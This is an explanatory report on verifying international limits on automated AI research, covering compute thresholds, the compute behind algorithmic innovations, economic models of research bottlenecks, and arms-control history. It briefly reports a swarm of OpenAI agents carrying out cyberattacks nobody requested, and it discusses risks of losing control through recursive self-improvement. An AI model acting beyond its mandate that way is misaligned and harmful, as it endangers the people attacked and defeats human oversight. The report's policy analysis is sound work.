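# Verifying International Agreements That Restrict Automated AI Research

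## What an agreement would restrict and what verification means

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to improve AI by proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. An international agreement to restrict it would require governments to keep it below an agreed limit, in their own laboratories and in companies on their territory. Verification is the part of such an agreement that lets each government find out whether the others are complying.

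The case for a limit usually starts from a feedback loop in which a better model does better research, which produces a still better model. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Claude's developer, Anthropic, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark call the extreme form of this loop recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. They thought AI had not reached that point and would not necessarily do so, but that it could happen sooner than most institutions are ready for and might raise the risk of people losing control of AI systems. Governments might want to slow the loop for that reason, but they would be unlikely to do so if a rival could continue in secret and take the lead. Debate about limits therefore quickly turns to how to verify them.

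### How a model gets better

Suppose a researcher suspects that a small change in how a model handles long documents would let it learn more from the same text. Someone writes the code for the change. The team then trains two small models on the same data, one with the change and one without, and the researcher compares how well each predicts text that neither has seen. If the change helps, the team repeats the comparison with larger models.

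Many promising ideas fail at this larger validation run. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports that practitioners see many changes do well in small tests but scale poorly, and that several of the most important innovations bring a different benefit at large scale than at small scale. The changes that survive go into the final training of a new model, the most expensive single step, which is followed by testing and release. Even before release, the company can use the finished model internally to help build the next one.

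AI agents, meaning models that run programs and pursue a task over many steps, now do much of this work. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Models have also improved at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, and the faster program must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

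In one project, AI agents carried out most of the research cycle. Anthropic gave a group of agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and scored them by how much of the gap between poor and perfect supervision they closed. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment and closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

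People still contribute mainly judgment about which problems matter, which results to trust, and when to give up. To test models' judgment, Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models only the work up to that point, and had another model judge whose next step was better. The company's best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. This sample favors the models because the human had made a mistake in every case. On 127 other moments, where the human's move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Even so, the models are improving, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, chiefly because of its growing ability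 to build the next generation of AI.

An agreement would therefore have to restrict part of a process in which people and machines already share nearly every step. Banning only the research that AI does entirely alone would leave most of today's work unrestricted, while banning all AI help would take coding tools away from every laboratory, including its safety teams.

### What the chips are doing

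All of this work runs on specialised chips, and most proposals for checking a limit start with those chips. The word "compute" has two senses that are easy to confuse. One is capacity, the amount of hardware someone has, often measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power. The other is work done, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) or in chip-hours. A thousand chips running for one day and a hundred running for ten days both come to 24,000 chip-hours. Both would use up the same amount of a compute budget, but a hidden cluster of a thousand chips would be much easier to find than one of a hundred.

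Chips do two basic kinds of work on a model, training and inference. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, and for a frontier model this usually takes thousands of closely linked chips running for weeks. Inference runs the finished model to produce output. Running one copy takes relatively few chips, but a popular product serves so many people at once that it needs a very large number in total.

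Experiments mix training and inference. A test of a new idea is typically a short training run, followed by some inference to score the result. When an AI agent does the research, it adds more inference, because it runs a model to read earlier results, think about them and write the next piece of code. At the hardware level, automated AI research is therefore a stream of inference that occasionally starts a training run, often a small one. An agent repairing a company's payroll software produces a fairly similar stream, without the training runs.

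### The limits on offer

Proposals to restrict this work take several forms.

- A prohibition would make specified kinds of capabilities research, meaning research that makes models more able or cheaper to train and run, illegal for people and machines alike.
- A compute cap would put a ceiling on the compute, or the share of it, that a developer may spend on capabilities research.
- A waiting period would set a minimum time before a developer may use a new model to improve later ones.
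- A model restriction would keep developers from building systems able to do AI research, or keep chips from running any model that inspectors have not approved.
- A speed limit, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants in legislation, would hold AI-driven improvement short of full recursive self-improvement.
- A conditional pause would stop frontier development for a time, provided that other leading developers verifiably stopped as well.

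To verify a cap, an inspector needs to know quantities and purposes, and to verify a waiting period, dates and which model did the work. To verify a prohibition, the inspector has to understand the content of the research. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the term "restricted research" for whatever an agreement prohibits, without specifying what that should be.

### What verification means

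Scher defines verification broadly, as the methods and actions that could make one party justifiably more confident that another is keeping to the agreed rules. No set of checks will make a government certain of this, so it has to decide how much doubt to accept. A friendly relationship or a well-staged laboratory tour may produce unjustified confidence. Evidence justifies confidence only to the extent that it would probably have looked different if the other side had been cheating.

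Outsiders might also be able to detect cheating without being able to verify compliance. Anthropic treats detectability as the lower standard, but considers even that much harder to meet for AI than for other technologies, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, its inputs have many ordinary uses, and whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. The company adds that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, which cannot be settled by technical means.

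In practice, verification combines four activities. In a declaration, a state or company lists its data centers, chips, models and research programs. A declaration proves nothing by itself, but inspectors can test its claims, and finding an unlisted site later is a serious matter even before anyone knows what went on there. Monitoring is the ongoing collection of information from a declared facility, for example from its activity logs or from inspectorate staff stationed there. In an inspection, inspectors visit a site to examine equipment and records and to question staff. A search for undeclared activity starts without a known location, and usually without the owner's cooperation, so it relies on satellite images, intercepted communications, purchase records or informants.

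The Chemical Weapons Convention has most of these. As Scher recounts, its members must declare relevant activities and give inspectors access to records, and inspectors may interview staff. Any member may also demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member's territory, and that state has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. It was meant to address a general problem, which is that monitoring and routine inspections cover only the sites inspectors already know about. A state could pass every check at its declared data centers and still violate an AI agreement somewhere else.

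### Who might break the rule

How much that gap matters depends on who is cheating. Scher considers three kinds of violator. The hardest to catch is a secret state project to build superintelligence, similar to the Manhattan Project, with excellent security and perhaps its own hidden data centers. Inspectors may not even suspect that such a project exists, so their main task is to discover it.

A known developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, by contrast, is easy to locate, generally obeys the law, and could agree to close monitoring. But it is very good at AI research, and its permitted work may look much like the forbidden kind. Inspectors would spend their time deciding whether a particular experiment or week of agent activity was prohibited.

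The remaining kind consists of small groups and lone researchers, such as rogue academics, some of them with ideological motives. Scher expects them to progress slowly, if at all, unless one of them finds a fundamentally new approach. He also gives an informal estimate, which he calls speculative, that criminal penalties would deter enough people to cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Automation makes this somewhat less reassuring, because a small group without expert colleagues may no longer need them if it can get a capable enough model and the chips to run it.

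Scher's catalog of 28 possible mechanisms follows roughly the same division. Eight are aimed at covert projects, and twelve at organizations that have declared themselves and accepted oversight. Five more check how declared chips are used. The last three are non-proliferation measures, which keep capable models, algorithms and data away from people who might misuse them. Scher acknowledges that five of the 28, including all three non-proliferation measures, are useful for confidence but aren't verification in the traditional sense. A government that prevents a violation has better grounds for believing that none occurred, even though it has collected no evidence about anyone's conduct.

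### The politics of 2026

During 2026 the subject moved from specialist papers into public politics, in large part because of AI companies. Anthropic wrote in a June essay that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In July an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" reportedly drew more than 1,000 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies. Amodei took up the phrase in September, citing the speed of recent progress and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with roughly an employee's access inside each frontier company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as verification allows. His November essay added an outline for legislation.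 Amodei favored slowing AI development but called a halt or pause both infeasible and undesirable, which is in tension with the option to pause that his company had wanted to create in June.

Governments also acted, mostly within a few days of one another. On September 21, 22 leaders and ministers, including the heads of government of Germany, Canada and Singapore, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asked UN member states to explore an international institution that could "enable verification", but did not mention automated research. Civil society groups wanted automated research included. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, and Brakel's *Statement* (2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, called for immediate limits and for investment in hardware that could verify a later deal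 between the United States and China. Neither country had signed the leaders' call. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Within the week, however, Washington and Beijing had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents, though Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using it. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and board oversight.

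No binding international limit on automated AI research appears to exist as of early December 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, even within the United States. The dialogue with China is for exchanging views on risks and benefits. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on minimum guardrails for AI in Shenzhen on November 19 and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The nearest thing to a working check is private. Amodei reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators under a voluntary commitment.

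## Why research limits are harder to check than training-run limits

Governments have begun to regulate AI models by the amount of compute used to train them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes two such rules. The EU AI Act places requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule, set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presented in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has much lower thresholds. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

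Inspectors have a fair chance of checking limits on training runs because a frontier run needs thousands of linked chips, which are conspicuous. The chips are expensive and have few other uses. They must combine their results after every step, so developers normally put them close together, and the run lasts long enough for an inspector or a satellite to notice it.

Research has none of these features. A patient team can run its small experiments one after another on the same few machines, and its agents' inference looks to an outsider like any other. The result is an idea, such as RMSNorm, a simpler way to rescale the numbers inside a network. RMSNorm takes a few lines of code, and anyone who receives them in a message can use them without repeating the experiments behind them.

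### Eight chips and 29,000 chips

A research project that needs 10²¹ FLOP would take eight H100s about 3.6 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, but real jobs leave it partly idle. If each chip reaches 40% of its peak, or 4 × 10¹⁴, eight of them perform 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the project takes 10²¹ ÷ (3.2 × 10¹⁵) = 312,500 seconds.

Completing a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days, or 8.64 million seconds, takes about 29,000 H100s, because each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.46 × 10²¹ operations in that time.

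| Compute | Where the figure comes up | Time on eight H100s | H100s needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | Roughly the training of GPT-2 (2019) | 3.6 days | Less than 1 |
| 10²² FLOP | Monitoring starts in the MIRI draft | 36 days | 3 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban starts in the MIRI draft | 10 years | 290 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | 99 years | 2,900 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | US AI Diffusion Framework | 990 years | 29,000 |

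The MIRI draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. This protects the training ban well, since 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But the same chips could complete about 200 experiments of 10²¹ FLOP in a year, each too small to require approval. Because models could keep improving through better algorithms, Scher and colleagues add restrictions on research itself. Chip counts do little to help check those restrictions. Scher calls a cluster of eight H100s effectively undetectable, because he knows of no method that would reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

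### How much compute an idea takes

The figure of eight chips comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett, also at MIRI, went through the technical reports on two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and on their predecessors. He listed 36 innovations that the developers had adopted in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For each innovation, he estimated the total compute used by every model trained for the original paper. He also recorded the capacity of the hardware where the paper gave enough detail.

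Some famous ideas took very little compute to develop. The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, including side experiments. Its inventors used one machine with eight chips of a much older type. A single H100 at 40% utilization could do the same work in 28 hours.

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible under two kinds of cap, one on the total operations a researcher may use in a given period and one on the hardware a researcher may own. A cap on operations equal to the compute that trained GPT-2 would still have allowed about half of them, as would a hardware cap of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

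His full list makes that result look somewhat less bleak for inspectors, because the two caps stop different innovations. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations, since they only rearrange a calculation whose answer is already known. But most of the nine are methods for spreading work over many chips, so testing them took many chips. ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among chips, needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s. Only about a third of the list would have fit under both caps.

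Research also came to use more compute over the decade the list covers. All eight of the innovations from 2024 exceeded the GPT-2 figure, and seven of them used more than 6 × 10²² FLOP. Work on the scale of 10²³ FLOP would take eight H100s about a year, or a hundred H100s a month. Barnett finds that the compute used to develop an innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), excluding innovations that used negligible compute. Hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold a year, but computing power per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold, so cheaper chips explain just part of the growth. If the trends hold, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at that level might slow progress, and they would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

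The estimates understate how much compute the researchers used, because papers describe the experiments that worked and leave out failed attempts. The estimates also often omit the larger tests that came later. But these researchers had plenty of compute and no reason to conserve it. Under a cap, they would run smaller tests and abandon bad ideas sooner, so their compute use doesn't show the minimum needed. Barnett also had no data on unpublished work at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and he left out everything after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning that now accounts for much of a model's skill.

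Failed experiments are probably the most important omission for verification, but they may help an inspector less than one would hope. Suppose each success takes ten times the compute the paper reports. A secret team with eight chips would then need 36 days instead of 3.6, but it would still have only eight chips to hide.

### Ideas that pay off only at scale

A better reason for optimism is that small experiments may not reveal which ideas matter. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from a small Transformer, one at a time and together, but could explain less than a tenfold gain.

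They suspected that the gain from a new method depends on the size of the training run. They measured this "compute-equivalent gain" as the factor by which the new method cuts the compute needed to match the old one. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, the type of network that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times more efficient at a more demanding level. Extrapolating to typical compute budgets in 2023, they estimated a 352-fold advantage. A second scale-dependent change, the "Chinchilla" rule for balancing a model's size against its training data, added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule together account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct.

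If progress generally works this way, a valuable idea may look mediocre or even harmful in a small test, and a limit on compute would make the idea harder to discover as well as to use. Scher points out that the larger validation runs are also easier for inspectors to detect.

But this holds for only some ideas, as the two leading cases show. By Barnett's estimates, the Chinchilla work took 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, more than a year of computing for eight H100s. The Transformer, whose benefit depends far more on scale, took about 2,600 times less. It already outperformed competing models in small tests, so its inventors could see that it was an improvement long before anyone knew how large the improvement was. A secret team could make such a discovery today and leave the large run to somebody else.

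The extrapolation is also long, because the largest model in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues had 29 million parameters and their analysis stops at 2023, before reinforcement learning became important. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for their finding, which is that developers came up with algorithms suited to large runs because they kept getting more compute. If so, a cap would push developers toward ideas that work on small clusters, which Barnett also considers plausible.

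### Does compute limit the pace of research?

An effective cap on research compute would keep the number of chips fixed while AI supplied more and more research labor. Economists have recently been trying to model this situation to learn whether software-only acceleration, meaning faster progress from better algorithms and data without more or better chips, could continue. The answer also determines how useful a successful chip count is to a verifier.

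In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) measure how easily research labor and compute can replace each other using the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can largely make up for missing experiments by choosing and designing them better. If σ is below 1, a shortage of either input limits what the other can achieve, and if σ is 0, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. In their model, when σ is below 1, AI labor alone can produce explosive progress only if each discovery makes the next proportional improvement easier to find, which they think is fairly implausible. The conditions for explosive progress are much easier to meet when σ is above 1.

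They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, by looking at how the mix of compute and staff changed as their relative prices changed. The estimate depended on how they measured compute. With raw compute, σ was 2.58, because chips became far cheaper relative to salaries and companies bought many more. They then counted experiments close to the size of a frontier model, assuming that experiments must grow with the models. The price of one such experiment rose faster than salaries, but companies kept paying it, and σ was −0.10, not statistically different from zero.

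Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu lacked data, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. That ratio comes from a single press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate, since it implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed.

Later work has narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute mixed and says the answer depends on whether experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, which nobody has established. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model in which halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete.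 However, they assume that experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms, and they acknowledge that this assumption rules out software-only acceleration.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) considers how the findings about scale affect forecasts of AI progress. Forecasters often divide the past growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs, and if the ratio is high enough, they expect progress to become self-reinforcing. But that efficiency was measured while training runs were getting larger, which overstates the gains from algorithms that work best at scale. Davidson illustrates the correction with invented numbers. A company's 2026 model uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and matches what its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to achieve, a gain of about 3.3. Trained with only the 2025 budget of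 10²⁵ FLOP, the new algorithms match what the old ones could do with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5. He guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, too short a time for compute to grow much, so he expects the real correction to be small. He asks companies to publish the figures needed to determine its size.

The evaluation organization METR attributed 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes more of it to compute. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for their experiments, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. He thinks this favors regulation that restricts research compute. His main model makes progress proportional to labor to the power of 0.55 times research compute to the power of 0.45. By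 that formula, cutting compute to a tenth would reduce progress to about 35% of its former pace, but a tenfold increase in labor would raise it about 3.5-fold, slightly more than canceling the cut.

On this evidence, a cap on experiments would probably slow research but would be unlikely to stop it, and no one can yet predict how large the slowdown would be. A cap that also covered the inference used by automated researchers would have a larger effect, because they need chips to run too.

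### What smaller training runs do to thresholds

Training runs are easier to check than research, but they are becoming harder to check too. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, although McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

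A rule set at 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have missed most of the year's Claude models. Lowering it to 10²⁵ would cover more of them, but inspectors would then have to find runs of 2,900 chips instead of 29,000. The threshold would also have to keep falling. The usual estimate is that the pretraining compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the recent decline is 16- to 60-fold a year when later training stages are included. If a capability takes 29,000 H100s a hundred days to train, a threefold decline would reduce that to about 9,600 H100s a year later. A 16-fold decline would reduce it to about 1,800, and a 60-fold decline to about 480.

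Total compute has also become a poorer guide to what a model can do. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, and it predicted capability fairly well. Developers now rely heavily on other methods, such as training on the output of stronger models, and regulators often don't count the compute used for them.

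The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called Kaplan's disclosure really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on compute verification. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require, and that the word "most" means the strongest models could have used more than 10²⁶. Nesov is right that the disclosure sets no upper limit. But it does make training limits depend more on research limits, because every efficiency gain that leaks from a laboratory reduces the number of chips a violator has to hide.

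### When the researchers are machines

Until recently, inspectors who could not find the chips could have watched the researchers instead. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter for frontier AI. A government that wanted a secret project would have had to recruit from this group, and rivals might have noticed when well-known scientists left their jobs, moved to the same city or stopped publishing.

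Automation removes much of that evidence. A state that obtains a capable enough model can run as many copies as its chips allow, and the copies have no careers to interrupt or colleagues who would notice their absence. Scher adds that smaller models can run on consumer hardware, which makes them considerably harder to detect than human researchers.

Automating research could make a declared laboratory easier to inspect. Scher expects intensive monitoring of AI systems to meet fewer legal and moral objections than intensive monitoring of people. A developer could record everything its agents read, write and run, and let inspectors search the record, while its human staff would never accept such monitoring of their own work.

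## What past attempts to limit research show

Arms control has mostly limited objects such as missiles and warheads, which an adversary can count. A few agreements have banned the research behind a weapon or required states to declare it. Their negotiators had to decide what to do about work that took place indoors and looked much like lawful science.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley points out that both figures were political judgments rather than technical experts' estimates. Each reflected how much doubt a government thought it should accept, when every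 inspection was also an opportunity to spy.

Suppose a country had 70 ambiguous tremors in a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random. Seven visits would have a 10% chance of including the test, and three visits a 4% chance. If ten of the tremors were secret tests, the chance of visiting at least one would be 68% with seven visits and 37% with three. More visits would have improved the chance of detection, but a government could not decide from these figures alone how many were enough.

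The talks produced no comprehensive ban. The treaty that the two governments signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspectors, and both governments kept testing underground for decades. Governments negotiating over AI could similarly limit large training runs but not research.

### The laboratory door

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defenses against nuclear missiles. It also banned developing, testing and deploying defenses based in space, at sea, in the air or on mobile launchers. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, each side monitored the other with its own satellites and other remote sensors ("national technical means"), and a joint Standing Consultative Commission oversaw compliance.

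The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not restrict laboratory research. Gerard Smith, the chief US negotiator, told the Senate that year that the ban on development began when a prototype or "breadboard model", a rough working assembly, entered field testing. Satellites can't see into a laboratory, and Smith said the difficulty of verifying earlier stages from a distance was an important reason for starting the ban at field testing.

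For large objects this worked fairly well. In 1983 US intelligence spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's periphery, facing outward. A memo since published by the US State Department called the radar an evident violation, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

In October 1985 the Reagan administration, which was pursuing space-based defenses under its Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), announced that the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed it to develop and test systems based on new physical principles, such as lasers. This claim rested on the wording of Article II, which defined an ABM system as one to counter strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. On the administration's broad reading, the treaty's ban on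 space-based testing covered only those three kinds of hardware. Anything newer fell under an attached statement, which the nonprofit NTI summarizes as a duty to discuss specific limits if such systems appeared. The narrow reading treated the list as a description of 1972 technology and applied the ban to anything that did the same job.

Harbour (1989), in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, finds the narrow reading much stronger. The word "currently" would be pointless if the list were complete. A Soviet negotiator had also agreed in September 1971 that the ban on mobile and space-based systems covered both present and future components. Harbour explains that the record was so unclear because neither side said exactly what it had in mind. Each wanted to learn about the other's laser research without revealing its own.

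After protests from Congress and NATO allies, Secretary of State George Shultz said that the broad reading was justified but that SDI would keep to the narrow one. Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond the narrow reading. The memo on Krasnoyarsk had found that reading sufficient for the planned $26 billion, five-year program. But by February 1987, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was telling Reagan that the costs of keeping to it had become very high because SDI was succeeding, according to the US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting*. The Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* tied the dispute over the treaty's meaning to the failure of the Reykjavik summit in October 1986.

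Even the narrow reading left gaps. It covered new devices "capable of substituting for" an interceptor, launcher or radar, and the Pentagon judged in secret whether its own plans fit that phrase. In 1988 it approved plans for Zenith Star, a powerful laser that would fire at rockets from orbit. It reasoned in part that the target rockets would accelerate downward, whereas real missiles climb, and that the laser turned too slowly to be a weapon. A Soviet observer could not have confirmed how fast the laser turned without a detailed inspection. That year Brent Scowcroft, soon to become national security adviser, proposed a simpler test, asking whether the United States would object if it saw the Soviets do the same thing.

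In later talks on space weapons, Soviet negotiators proposed to ban some research as well. The CIA's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* reports that they were inconsistent about which stage the ban would cover, at least partly because the Soviet Union and the United States developed weapons in different steps. Early on they used the term "experimental model", which in Soviet practice usually meant a device built in a research institute to show that an idea could work. The Clinton administration returned to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty in 1993, and President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001.

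The episode suggests that an AI agreement should define restricted research by what it achieves and state explicitly that future methods count. A list of the techniques in use in 2026 would become outdated faster than a list of interceptors and radars did. The parties should also agree in advance on who interprets the text, because they will be more tempted to reinterpret it if the research goes well.

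A limit on field testing is harder to apply to AI research. The nearest equivalent would be a limit on the larger runs used to validate promising changes. A space laser had to be tested outside the laboratory before anyone could be sure that it worked, but a large AI experiment can run in the same data center as the small ones, on machines that also serve customers. Satellite images of the building would look the same either way, so verifying even this limit would require the operator's cooperation.

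### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in the same year, has a much broader ban and almost no means of checking compliance. It forbids states to develop, produce or keep biological agents of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful purpose. A member that suspects another of a violation can consult it and then complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate (Tuzmukhamedov 2021). The convention has no inspectorate, so it has no equivalent of the challenge inspections under the later Chemical Weapons Convention or the resident inspectors at some nuclear plants.

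A British draft of the Biological Weapons Convention banned research and provided for on-site verification, but the US and Soviet negotiators deleted both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). According to Cross (2021), American officials thought Moscow was unlikely to accept inspectors, and the US negotiator called the result a "gentleman's agreement". The draft also lost a provision for an automatic UN investigation when a state complained of a biological attack, and a member of the British Parliament asked about restoring it (Hansard, 1971).

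At the end of 1971, just before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons program. By Leitenberg's account, the program comprised 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some of them in a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight plants could start making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. An anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 raised suspicion abroad, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no inspector had the right to visit the site. The breakthrough came in October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention took effect, when the director of a major laboratory defected to Britain.

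The Soviet biological weapons program continued after it was exposed. Between May 1990 and July 1991, US and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close it, but Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. In September 1992 Russia agreed to give access to its military biological facilities, but its negotiators stalled over the details until the talks ended in 1996. US and European aid programs had more success, gaining access to Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites through efforts to convert them to civilian work. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

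The convention's members later tried to add a way to verify compliance. In 1991 they set up a group of government experts known as VEREX, which studied 21 possible measures, ranging from surveys of scientific publications to sampling and continuous monitoring on site. The experts found that no single measure could establish compliance, but that some combinations could help. Members began negotiating a binding protocol in 1995. The effort collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not make compliance verifiable and would put biodefense work and companies' secrets at risk. Dando and Whitby (2025) think the convention is unlikely to be strengthened quickly, and expect that any future attempt will probably need declarations, visits and inspections.

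Both American objections could apply to the same inspection. An inspector might see enough of a laboratory to learn its trade secrets but not enough to know what the work is for. AI inspections carry the same serious risk, because a short piece of code may be worth a great deal to a competitor but reveal little about an experiment's purpose.

Since 1986, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have agreed to exchange declarations, which now cover, according to NTI, past offensive and defensive research programs going back to 1946. These are political commitments, and no inspectorate checks them. Defensive research is especially hard to judge. The Acronym Institute cites a warning from Ken Alibek, a Soviet defector, that modeling actual weapons can imply offensive preparations, especially when the details are secret. AI safety teams face a similar problem when they train a model to deceive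 so that they can study deception.

The convention also lacks a reliable way to settle an accusation. In September 2022 Russia convened a formal meeting over alleged violations by Ukraine and the United States. Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* (2022) reports that the members reached no consensus on whether the allegations had merit. An AI agreement that exempts safety research would need to name someone who can examine the work and decide whether it qualifies.

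### Declaring research instead of banning it

Nuclear safeguards offer a more modest approach. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had secretly pursued nuclear weapons while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was checking its declared material. In response, the IAEA's board approved a voluntary Model Additional Protocol in 1997. Ordinary safeguards track nuclear material, but the protocol also requires participating states to declare certain research that uses none, such as developing a centrifuge that has never held uranium.

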